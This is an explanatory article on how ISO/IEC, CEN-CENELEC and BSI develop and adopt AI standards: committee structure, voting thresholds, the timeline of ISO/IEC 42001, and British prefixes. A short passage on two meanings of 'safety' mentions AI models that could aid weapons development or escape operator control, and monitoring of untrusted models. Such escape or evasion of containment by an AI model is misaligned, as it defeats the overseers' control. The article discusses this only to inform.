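# International AI safety standards bodies and the relation of British and other national standards to ISO and IEC work

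## What standards are and which bodies write them for AI

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed documents that define the field's terms, set out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, or describe how to measure and test those systems. They come mainly from a joint committee of two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National bodies publish many of these texts under their own names. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, sells the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI as BS EN ISO/IEC 22989. The prefixes show that it is a British, European and international standard.

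Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they still matter. Buyers include them in tenders, auditors issue certificates against them, and the European Union's AI Act gives a legal benefit to companies that follow certain European standards. How much assurance a standard can give about the safety of an AI system depends on what kind of document it is and who agreed to it.

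### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2 (2004), a general vocabulary of standardisation that the two organisations have since reviewed and confirmed. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a page from Croatia's national standards body, HZN, reproduces the wording, which defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition covers how a document is agreed and approved, not the quality of its content. An AI developer's own safety policy is therefore not a standard in this sense unless it has been established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, even if it is stricter than anything ISO has published and is widely copied by other firms.

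Consensus also has a special meaning here. *Formal AI Standardization* (Jones and Tan, 2023), a set of slides by two BSI standards managers, quotes the Guide 2 definition: general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the concerned interests. The process must also try to take account of all parties' views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. A text can therefore go ahead despite an objection that fades, concerns a minor point, or comes from someone the committee does not consider important.

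Deciding whose interests are important is difficult in AI because the people a system affects rarely take part in writing the standards. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes committees in which the staff of large technology companies have disproportionate influence, while civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), on the European Trade Union Confederation's website, is meant to widen participation by reporting on the work of the European and ISO/IEC committees, but it does not pay for anyone's time.

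The letters in the title of an ISO or IEC document show its standing. A title with no extra letters, such as ISO/IEC 42001, belongs to a full International Standard. "TS" marks a technical specification, which, according to the ISO text reproduced in Certifico's *ISO deliverables*, covers work still under technical development or a subject on which a full standard may only come later. "TR" marks a technical report, which ISO explains provides information, not requirements, so nobody can conform to one.

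ISO has two quicker types of document for urgent needs. A publicly available specification (PAS) lasts at most six years before ISO either converts it into a full standard or withdraws it. The road-vehicle committee chose this type in 2024 for ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in cars. An International Workshop Agreement comes from a workshop outside the usual committees. The abbreviation PAS can confuse British readers because BSI also publishes its own PASs, which Jones and Tan call "sponsored standards" and rank below national ones. ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology also uses PAS to name a route by which an outside consortium's specification can become a full ISO/IEC standard.

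A full International Standard may contain guidance without any requirements. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of an AI system, is one example. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, does contain requirements. Drafters use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The distinction matters because an auditor can certify someone only against a requirement.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, person or organisation has met stated requirements. IEC divides it into testing, inspection, verification, certification and auditing. ISO does not issue certificates. A certifier audits the company, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. In Britain, the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers who audit AI management systems.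 A draft of ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design assessment schemes for AI systems, was open for comment until 3 November 2026, according to *International Standards on AI*, a list from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

### Four things a standard can govern

"AI standard" is a loose phrase, and much confusion about what these documents can assure comes from not asking what a given one governs.

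Some standards set out shared terminology. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI concepts, ISO/IEC 23053 gives a common description of systems that use machine learning, and ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information a developer might disclose for transparency. These documents influence later standards, which borrow their definitions.

Other standards govern an organisation's processes. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known of these for AI, is a management system standard in the same family as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assess risks, employ competent staff and carry out internal audits. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management. A company can follow a process standard fully and still release a poor system.

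Standards typically specify a product's own properties. MPEG-4, for example, fixes how video is encoded, so a player can be tested on whether it decodes the result. AI has few standards of this kind. Some cover technical interfaces at the edges of the field, such as ITU-T Y.3172, which defines the data formats and control points for putting machine learning into 5G networks. ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities an AI system might have but sets no minimum level for them.

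Test methods set out how a laboratory should measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the performance of machine-learning classifiers, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to assess the robustness of neural networks. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), it is the first international standard of its kind. A test method need not include a pass mark. If it doesn't, a regulator, a customer or the developer has to decide what score is sufficient.

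ITU groups AI standards differently, into standards for management systems, assessing individual systems, auditors and technical implementation, plus practice guides for engineers. This scheme has no category for vocabulary, but it keeps the important distinction between examining an organisation and examining a system.

Recent ISO/IEC documents mostly cover organisations or stop short of setting requirements. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), from the two bodies' AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, describes the eight documents the committee had published in the previous year. Two are technical reports, on beneficial AI and environmental sustainability. Two are technical specifications, which describe approaches to explaining a model's behaviour and treating unwanted bias. Two concern data quality, and the other two are the impact-assessment guidance and the rules for certifiers. Judging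 by those descriptions, none sets a performance level that an AI system must reach.

### Who the bodies are

The organisations that write these texts differ in who may join and in what happens to a text once it is finished.

| Body | Members | Standing of its texts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | One national standards body per country | International Standards; each country chooses whether to adopt them |
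| IEC | One national committee per country | The same, for electrical and electronic technology |
| ITU | Governments, joined by companies and universities | "Recommendations", voluntary unless national law takes them up |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies of the EU states and several neighbours, including the UK | European Standards, which every member must publish nationally |
| ETSI | Companies, public agencies and other organisations directly | European Standards and its own specifications, mostly for telecommunications |
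| National bodies (BSI, DIN, ANSI, SAC) | Varies by country | National standards, many of them adopted from the bodies above |
| IEEE | Individual engineers and companies | IEEE standards, voluntary, with no duty on any country to adopt them |

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have run their own AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), since 2021. The committee's work matters because when CEN and CENELEC approve a European Standard, their members must withdraw national standards that conflict with it (see table). ISO and IEC cannot require anyone to withdraw a national standard.

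The national bodies have equal places at ISO but differ in their legal status and ties to government. BSI holds a Royal Charter, and the government appointed it as the UK's national standards body. Germany's DIN is a private association that the federal government recognises by contract. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that mostly accredits other American standards writers and drafts little itself. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is a government agency. A "national position" at ISO can therefore range from a compromise negotiated among companies and academics to something much closer to state policy.

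Engineers and companies join the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) directly rather than through national bodies, and its standards, such as IEEE 7000 on building ethical concerns into system design, go directly to users. Hundreds of industry consortia work in a similar way. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) acknowledges that many new information technology standards begin in consortia because people see them as easier and faster, and because most give their documents away free. Consortium specifications can still become ISO/IEC standards, and the World Wide Web Consortium is one of 18 organisations approved to submit specifications for conversion.

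Some bodies publish influential methods for AI but are not formal AI standards bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use as if it were a standard. OIML lists it among "further relevant standards and guidelines". The government institutes that test advanced models are also outside the formal system. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart, inside NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that publishes benchmarks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers.

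None of these needs to reach consensus as Guide 2 defines it before publishing, which is largely why they can move quickly and also why their texts cannot become British or European Standards without further steps. Singapore's proposal shows one way to bring such work into the formal standards process. ISO/IEC 42119-8 builds on test kits that the country's media and technology regulator had developed, and Singapore then brought the work to ISO and IEC as a member country.

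### The ISO/IEC committee for AI

Information technology falls within the remit of both ISO and IEC, so they handle it through one joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, to avoid duplicate or conflicting standards. By its own 2025 figures, JTC 1 has 47 participating national bodies, more than 4,500 experts, 24 subcommittees and over 3,600 published standards. The rules of procedure took a long time to merge. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) announced a single rulebook, effective 5 October 2026, to replace a shared text with separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1.

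The subcommittee for AI is SC 42, which JTC 1 proposed in Vladivostok in 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018, and ISO and IEC completed its approval in May, after it had agreed to add societal concerns to its programme. Its remit is to be the focus of JTC 1's standardisation programme on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. SC 42 writes what its members call horizontal standards, which apply across industries, while the committees for cars or medical devices can write their own AI texts, as the road-vehicle committee did.

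ANSI runs the secretariat, so it supplies the committee manager and handles the documents and ballots. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also American, and his current term runs to the end of 2027. These roles give the United States a say in agendas and timetables but no extra vote, and convenors from other countries lead most of the drafting groups. Five working groups cover foundational standards (with an Irish convenor), data (American), trustworthiness (Irish), use cases and applications (Japanese) and computational approaches (Chinese). Six active joint working groups cover subjects shared with other committees: testing, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and financial systems. Both convenors of the testing group are British.

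SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020, according to an archived ISO committee page. Its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) reported 32 less than four years later.

| Date | Published | In development | Participating members | Observing members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 16 | ISO |
| 2023 | 20 | 30 | 37 | 22 | Jones and Tan |
| September 2024 | 32 | 44 | 40 or 45 | 25 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |
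| September 2025 | 40 | 61 | 49 | 26 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |

The 2024 plan gives the number of participating members as 40 on one page and 45 on another. The lower figure is probably right, since the 2025 plan reports growth of about 15% to a total of 75 national bodies, which fits a starting total of 65 (40 plus 25) but not 70. ISO's current committee page lists 59 SC 42 standards that contribute to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but it is unclear whether that count includes drafts, so it cannot be used to extend the series. Not every member attends meetings. The hosts of the April 2026 meeting in Singapore expected somewhat more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts.

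SC 42 had more than 85 liaisons with other committees and outside organisations in September 2025. Liaison partners can see and comment on documents but cannot vote. The ISO and IEC committees among them cover subjects from nuclear plant instrumentation to lifts and escalators. Outside organisations in category A, the fuller kind of liaison, include IEEE, ITU, ETSI, the European Commission, Consumers International, ETUC and MLCommons. Those in category C, such as the European Parliament, take part only at the level of a working group. ISO's list does not include the Frontier Model Forum or any government AI safety institute, although these organisations know most about testing the strongest models. Their staff can still take part through a national delegation, which in Britain means going through BSI's AI committee, ART/1.

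### Two meanings of "safety"

A machinery engineer and a researcher at an AI safety institute can both spend their careers on "AI safety" and read almost none of the same material.

To the engineer, the word usually means functional safety: the part of a machine's safety that depends on some control function working correctly when needed. A press must stop when a hand enters it. The engineer identifies the hazard, specifies the function that guards against it, and asks how likely that function is to fail. SC 42 began work on this in April 2020. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that the project covered three arrangements:

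- AI inside the safety function itself, as when a neural network watches the camera that stops the press.
- A conventional safety function around equipment that AI controls, such as a mechanical speed limiter on a robot arm.
- AI as a design tool, used to develop a safety function that may contain no AI when it runs.

The result was a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, so it set no requirements. As agreement grows, the work is moving to more formal types of document. A joint group with an IEC committee on industrial control is now writing requirements in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, and its plans include a possible later move to a full International Standard.

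The second meaning is the prevention of severe harm from very capable AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or one that escapes its operators' control. This is what the government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum mostly have in mind, and the methods of functional safety do not easily apply to it. A general-purpose model has no single function whose failure rate an engineer could estimate. It can also cause harm while working correctly, for example by giving an accurate, well-organised answer to a question about cultivating a pathogen. Putting a conventional safeguard around an AI system that nobody fully trusts does resemble the monitoring and containment that developers apply to their strongest models. But a limiter on a robot arm guards against a hazard that its designers could specify beforehand, which is harder to do for a general-purpose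 model.

SC 42's programme mostly covers the first meaning, along with a broad middle ground of bias, transparency and data quality that fits neither. It has begun to extend beyond these subjects. New projects in the year to September 2025 included the reporting of AI incidents and the risks of generative AI, and the Singaporean proposal on red teaming followed in 2026. Priorities can change quickly. The committee's September 2025 roadmap had reserved the red-teaming proposal's number, 42119-8, for machine-learning systems that keep learning in use, and had placed that work more than five years away. In the same roadmap, the working group on computational approaches listed a "potential AGI related topic", also more than five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

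## How ISO and IEC agree an AI standard

A subject on SC 42's roadmap becomes a standard only if enough countries agree to start the work, settle on a text and then vote for it. Part 1 of the *ISO/IEC Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the common rulebook that took effect in October 2026, sets out the procedure. A project normally has 36 months to reach its final vote, and the ISO or IEC office cancels it if it misses that deadline. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, under earlier rules. That took about 40 months, two-thirds of which passed before countries had a draft to vote on.

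### Who drafts and who votes

Each national body chooses its status in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A P-member that misses a single proposal, enquiry or final ballot gets a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. Abstaining counts as taking part, and the Directives encourage a country to abstain when it has no relevant experts or its experts cannot agree.

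Every country has one vote. In a joint committee such as SC 42, a country with separate ISO and IEC members must choose one of them to cast its vote. The chair has no vote, and nobody may vote by proxy.

Working groups write the text by consensus. The experts whom participating members appoint to these groups act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. An engineer whom BSI nominates can therefore help write a clause that BSI later votes against, once its mirror committee has discussed the whole draft. Experts from category A liaison organisations also act in a personal capacity, but people from category C organisations officially represent the organisation that sent them.

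Countries have equal weight in a ballot but not in drafting, because a country with thirty experts can follow every project while a country with only one has to choose. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 says it had more than 800 experts in September 2024. A committee may cap the number of experts each member appoints, but the Directives do not require it to.

### From proposal to publication

| Stage | Text | Who decides | Time in the 2026 rules |
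|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members, by vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Working group, by consensus | No set length |
| Committee | Committee draft | Chair, who judges whether participating members agree | 8 to 16 weeks for each round of comments |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (in ISO, a "DIS") | All national bodies, by vote | 12 weeks |
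| Approval | Final draft (an "FDIS") | All national bodies, by vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO or IEC office, which corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |
| Review | Published standard | Committee | Within 5 years for a first edition |

A company that wants a standard must persuade a national body, a committee or a category A liaison organisation to propose it. The proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of those supporters must also name experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if the country gives a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good. If a subject is still immature, the committee can first study it as a preliminary work item for up to 24 months, which do not count towards the 36-month development period.

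A project leader then works with the experts until they agree on a working draft. Next, countries, rather than individual experts, comment on a committee draft. This is their main chance to change the content, and the committee has to respond to every comment.

The chair decides whether there is consensus, after consulting the committee manager. Under the Directives, the committee's leadership decides case by case whose interests are important enough for their sustained opposition to count. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve such opposition but may proceed if that fails, and the objector can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of participating members can settle it.

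The chair may also skip the committee draft. This used to need a committee decision, according to *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, a circular to ISO's members (Rossi, 2026). Skipping the draft saves at least eight weeks, but countries then first see the text when they have to vote on it.

Every national body may vote on the enquiry draft, including those that do not belong to the committee. A national body that would accept the draft only with technical changes has to vote against it and send technical comments. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it normally sends the revised text to a final vote. If the draft fails, the committee can revise it and hold another vote, return it to the committee stage, turn it into a technical specification or drop the project.

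Nobody can make technical changes to the final draft. ISO or IEC files any comments for the next review, so a weakness that a country spots at this point stays in the standard unless enough members reject the whole text.

The review rules change in May 2027. Each document will carry a "stability date", the year until which users can expect it to stay the same, and the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw the document before then. The date can be up to five years ahead for a first edition and up to twelve years ahead after each confirmation. Twelve years would be a very long time in AI, but SC 42 can choose an earlier date and can start a revision at any time.

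### How the votes count

Enquiry drafts and final drafts have to pass the same two tests. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count in either test.

Suppose 30 participating members vote and no other country does. If 21 vote for the draft and 9 against, the draft has 70% support and passes the two-thirds test. But the 9 negative votes are 30% of the total, over the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails.

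Small changes can reverse this result. If two of the nine objectors send no technical comments, their votes don't count and the draft passes by 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter of the votes negative. It also passes with all nine objections counted if six countries from outside the participating membership vote in favour, since 9 is a quarter of 36.

When only participating members vote, the one-quarter limit is always the stricter test because it requires 75% support. The two-thirds test matters when many other countries vote. If participating members vote 18 to 12 in favour and another 18 countries also vote in favour, only a quarter of all votes are negative, but the draft fails because just 60% of participating members support it. Countries that took no part in the committee can therefore help a draft pass, but not if more than a third of the participating members that vote oppose it.

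The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) describes a 2026 ruling by ISO's technical management board on working groups that several committees share. Under the ruling, only participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds test, so the choice of lead committee can decide a close vote.

The rule on technical comments may matter more for AI standards than for standards on screw threads. A country might think a standard on emotion recognition should not exist, but to be sure its vote counts, it has to present that view as a technical objection. If the committee manager doubts that the comments are technical and the two sides cannot agree, the technical management board takes up the matter.

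### How long ISO/IEC 42001 took

Public records give most of the dates for ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page on AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks AI standards, lists the start of the "pre-draft" stage and the dates of the enquiry draft and publication. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), shows when voting opened and closed.

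| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2020 | Pre-draft stage begins | – |
| 9 November 2022 | Enquiry draft | 26 months |
| 6 October 2023 | Final vote opens | 11 months |
| 1 December 2023 | Final vote closes | 8 weeks |
| 18 December 2023 | Publication | 17 days |

The process took 1,209 days. That count probably starts when the project was accepted, so it would leave out any earlier work on the proposal.

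Two-thirds of the time passed before the enquiry draft appeared. The final vote and publication together took 73 days, or 6% of the total, so even a much shorter final ballot would have saved little time.

Under the 2026 rules, this project's 36 months would have run out on 26 August 2023, but ISO/IEC did not release the final draft until 22 September. SC 42 would have needed the single extension of up to 12 months that the rules now allow for a full standard.

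The British public had seven weeks, including Christmas, to comment in a process that took more than three years. BSI published the enquiry draft on 14 November 2022, with a deadline of 2 January 2023, according to its catalogue entry, *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022).

The text changed between the enquiry draft and the final draft. The 2022 scope, which AI Standards Hub reproduces, describes a document that "helps the organization" use AI responsibly and meet "applicable regulatory requirements". In the final draft, the document "is intended to help", and the word "regulatory" is gone. This more cautious wording makes it harder for a seller to present the standard as a route to legal compliance. A round of national comments can produce small corrections of this kind.

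### Quicker routes

Committees that cannot wait for a full standard have several alternatives. The times below are totals of the usual ballot and comment periods and do not include drafting.

| Route | Votes needed to publish | Ballots and comment periods | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard | Both tests, with all national bodies voting | 38 weeks | – |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of participating members voting | 20 weeks | The enquiry vote by all national bodies |
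| ISO or IEC publicly available specification | Simple majority of participating members voting | 8 weeks | The wider vote, and any life beyond six years |
| Technical report | Simple majority of participating members voting | 8 weeks | All requirements and recommendations |
| Adoption of an existing text | Both tests, with all national bodies voting | 16 weeks | The chance to change the text |

A technical specification can contain requirements, so a laboratory or company can use it. But the Directives permit specifications that offer different solutions to the same problem, provided that none conflicts with an International Standard. The same applies to publicly available specifications. A committee that cannot agree on one method may end up publishing two, so users get a document sooner but have to choose between the methods.

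SC 42 published a specification on machine-learning classifiers, ISO/IEC TS 4213, in 2022 as a first step towards a full standard. ISO now lists the full standard at the enquiry stage. It would replace the specification and also cover regression, clustering and recommendation. Laboratories have been able to work from the specification in the meantime, although they may have to change their methods when the full standard is published.

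The adoption process is for texts that another organisation has already published. In October 2026 it replaced the "fast-track" procedure and JTC 1's route for consortium specifications. A participating member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison organisation can propose a text with its publisher's consent. A consortium can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", a status that requires a two-thirds vote and initially lasts two years.

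Participating members then have four weeks to vote on whether to consider the text, again with a two-thirds threshold. If they agree and the chair finds enough consensus, the text goes directly to a 12-week enquiry ballot. A successful text moves straight to publication, and the committee keeps any technical comments for a later revision. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends, unless the proposer chose at the start to have the document join the normal process instead.

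This procedure suits a specification that companies already use and that would be costly to change. It is less suitable for a disputed subject, because national bodies can only accept or reject a text negotiated elsewhere by people they did not choose. The approval thresholds are the same as for any other standard.

The lighter routes are not always quicker. SC 42's technical report on functional safety, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), came out in January 2024, seven months late and about 45 months after work on the subject began. ISO/IEC 42001 took less time, though the two start dates may not mark exactly the same step. A simple-majority ballot does not help much if the experts need years to write the text.

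### Is consensus too slow for AI?

Critics of formal standards argue that AI changes faster than committees can agree, and the dates of ISO/IEC 42001 give them a good deal of support. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the date of the standard's enquiry draft. By the time the standard was published, large language models had made AI "red hot", as Jones and Tan put it in 2023.

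SC 42 also tends to miss its own dates. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) appeared four months late. Jones and Tan's 2023 list of forthcoming standards gives July 2024 for ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers, which came out a year later. The list also gives March 2026 for ISO/IEC 42102, on describing what AI systems can do, but the standard was still in ISO's enquiry ballot that June. One exception is the guidance on impact assessment, which was due in August 2025 and was out by September.

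How much this delay matters depends on the document. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages whatever AI it has, so chatbots did not make it obsolete. Delay matters more for a test method. If members accepted Singapore's red-teaming proposal during 2026, the project would have until 2029 to reach its final vote, or 2030 with an extension. The models and attacks the proposal was written for would be long out of date by then. The standard could still be useful if it described how to plan and report a test, but not if it gave a fixed list of attacks.

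The usual argument against faster work is that it would mean less agreement and worse standards, and the Directives reflect this view. They call consensus "a necessary condition" for standards that people will accept and widely use, and they require enough time to settle significant technical disagreements before the final vote. They also discourage delegates from raising substantial new points at meetings, because other countries then have no chance to consult at home. Twelve weeks is not long for a national body to circulate a draft, collect comments from volunteers and settle one position, though it may seem long to a software developer. If the deadlines were shorter, the groups with the fewest staff would probably drop out first.

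This is a good defence of the ballots and comment rounds, but they usually take only 38 weeks, about a quarter of the 36 months. ISO/IEC 42001 was with SC 42 and its experts for 26 months before all national bodies could vote on it. Some of that time went on negotiation, and some was probably lost because the experts are volunteers who have other jobs and meet only occasionally. SC 42 could reduce that lost time without taking anything away from the countries that vote. The new time limits encourage this, though a strict deadline may also tempt a committee to remove a difficult clause instead of resolving it.

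AI might save some drafting time. IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, whose second version came out in 2026, sets different rules for AI tools depending on who supplies them. Participants may use tools they obtain themselves, whether free or paid for, to brainstorm, do research and write emails, but not to edit draft standards. They may use tools licensed by ISO or IEC to edit or translate drafts, produce charts for them and transcribe meetings. They may also transcribe meetings with tools licensed by a national body, but using those tools to edit or translate drafts is only a "maybe" until ISO and IEC members finish their trials. Under the guidance, participants should not put confidential or copyright material into unlicensed tools.

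ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) links the guidance to a wider effort by standards bodies to speed up consensus "without sacrificing rigor", but the permitted uses are modest. Better translation could help delegates who do not work in English, and automatic transcripts could save committee managers some work. The guidance's examples, which are not exhaustive, include improving a draft but not writing one from scratch. Participants may not use AI to attend meetings or make decisions for them, so negotiations still take as long as the participants need.

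## How an ISO/IEC text becomes a British Standard

Only BSI can turn an ISO/IEC text into a British Standard. It usually adopts the text unchanged, either by choice, as a member of ISO and IEC, or because CEN and CENELEC have made the text a European Standard, which BSI has to publish. BSI chose to publish ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, then had to publish it again in 2026 after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. The second version has the same requirements under a longer name.

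### BSI's appointment as the national body

BSI dates from 1901 and holds a Royal Charter, but no statute backs its status as the national standards body, as BSI (2024) acknowledged when it renewed its agreement with the government in October 2024. The agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding* (UK Government and BSI, 2024), replaced one from 2002 and is not legally binding. In it, the government recognises BSI as the UK member of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC and promises to respect its independence. BSI agrees to serve the public interest, consult the public on all its standards and help produce any standard that the government needs for legislation or procurement.

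The government can influence AI standards without giving BSI orders. According to the government's guidance page *Standardisation*, the Department for Business and Trade sponsors BSI and pays grants towards its standards work, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on digital standards. The government also has a seat on the BSI policy committee that oversees all the technical committees, and civil servants sit on the AI committee.

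BSI also earns money from certification, so the memorandum puts a "ring fence" around its national role. BSI may spend the grants only on that role and may not run its standards work to benefit its commercial side. The government could not enforce these terms in court, but if BSI broke them, it could presumably cut the grants or recognise another body.

### How the British AI committee works

BSI's *ART/1*, the committee's public page, lists three tasks: mirroring SC 42, mirroring JTC 21 and producing a separate national programme. The same people can therefore follow a text from its first ISO/IEC draft to its adoption in Europe.

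ART/1 had 118 experts in 2023, according to Jones and Tan. About 24% came from universities and research institutions, 18% from large companies, 14% from smaller firms, 6% from government and 4% from non-profit organisations. Another 16% took part as individuals. Jones later said in an interview for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, that the committee had grown to about 150. Its members came from more than 40 small and medium-sized firms and from organisations including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Qualcomm, the law firm DLA Piper and the National Cyber Security Centre.

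Seventeen ART/1 experts belonged to the SC 42 working group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, alongside more than 80 from other countries. Britain thus supplied about one in six of the drafters, though it had only one vote among dozens on the standard.

BSI sets out its rules for committees in BS 0, *A standard for standards* (2021), which is itself a British Standard. Members normally represent an organisation with a collective interest, such as a trade association, a university or a consumer group, although BSI can also admit companies and individuals. BSI decides who joins and need not explain a refusal. The list of organisations on a committee is public, but BSI keeps the names of individual members confidential to protect them from lobbying. A committee is likely to count as unbalanced if one type of interest dominates it, but BS 0 sets no numerical limit.

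The chair of ART/1 seeks consensus on how the UK should vote, rather than polling the members. A member with a fundamental objection has to raise it by a deadline, because BSI treats silence as agreement. If there is no consensus, the UK abstains. ISO and IEC ignore abstentions when they count votes, so a large enough minority on ART/1 can stop the UK from supporting a draft but cannot make it vote against one.

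ART/1 sends delegates and experts to international and European meetings. Delegates attend the full committees with instructions from ART/1 and must be able to justify departing from them. Experts join the drafting groups, where they may not represent any interest group. BSI still expects them to take a brief from ART/1 beforehand and holds them accountable to it afterwards, which is in tension with the ISO/IEC rule that drafting experts act in a personal capacity.

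People outside the committee can comment when BSI publishes an enquiry draft. The comment period is usually at least 60 days, a minimum BSI takes from the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. BS 0 allows a shorter period in exceptional cases, and the period for ISO/IEC 42001 was seven weeks. ART/1 considers the comments and can reject any of them, then compiles a British response and advises BSI on the vote.

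BSI may also withhold comments from the committee if they are offensive, vexatious or part of a campaign by a "vested interest". It is unclear whether that last category would cover, for example, hundreds of letters about a facial recognition standard organised by a civil-liberties group. BSI does not consult widely on the final draft, so commenters have no second chance to influence the content.

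In mid-June 2026 BSI listed 110 ART/1 items as in progress, 45 as published and 12 as withdrawn. The figure of 110 overstates how much work was under way. It counts a proposal on AI system logging from April 2023 and a proposal from December 2022 to adopt ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks. It also counts a specification on the reliability of AI systems that was not due to enter drafting until October 2026. Other items were current, such as guidance on the risks of generative AI, which had entered drafting that month.

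### What the prefixes mean

The letters at the start of a British reference show which bodies have approved the text.

| Prefix | Origin of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BS | BSI's own committees | BS 10102-1, on data-driven organisations |
| BS ISO/IEC | ISO and IEC, adopted directly by BSI | BS ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems |
| BS EN | A European body | BS EN 18286, on quality management under the EU's AI Act |
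| BS EN ISO/IEC | ISO and IEC, adopted first in Europe and then by BSI | BS EN ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terms |
| PD | Various; BSI publishes the text without making it a British Standard | PD ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety |

BSI labels technical specifications and technical reports PD, for "Published Document", because they lack some of the defining characteristics of a British Standard, which include open consultation and agreement by a broadly representative committee. A contract that requires a supplier to follow "British Standards on AI" would therefore not cover PD ISO/IEC TS 4213, the specification for testing classifiers, unless the contract also named it.

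The year at the end of a BS EN ISO/IEC reference is the year of the European edition. BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, for example, contains a text that SC 42 finished in 2023. Someone who read "2026" as the date of the content might expect it to reflect AI developments after 2023.

### A choice under ISO, a duty under CEN and CENELEC

BSI's policy is to adopt every international standard unless it has a sound reason not to, although membership of ISO and IEC does not oblige it to adopt any. It consults the relevant committee first. BSI gives three reasons for not adopting a standard: a European Standard already covers the subject, the committee prefers an existing British Standard, or the committee justifies not adopting the text. BSI normally adopts ISO/IEC texts unchanged, while some other countries make changes of their own.

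BSI has much less freedom with European Standards. CEN-CENELEC's current rulebook, *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), requires members to give each European Standard the status of a national standard, normally within six months, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The national version must be identical in technical content and presentation, apart from translation. If the standard offers options, the national body must leave the choice to the user.

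A British Standard can therefore be a document that the British committee opposed. BSI's approval of a BS EN confirms that BSI followed the right procedures but, according to BS 0, does not necessarily mean that BSI approves of the text. ART/1 can explain its concerns in a national foreword, which is the only sign of British disagreement. It can also give longer advice in a national annex, but neither the foreword nor the annex may change what the standard requires.

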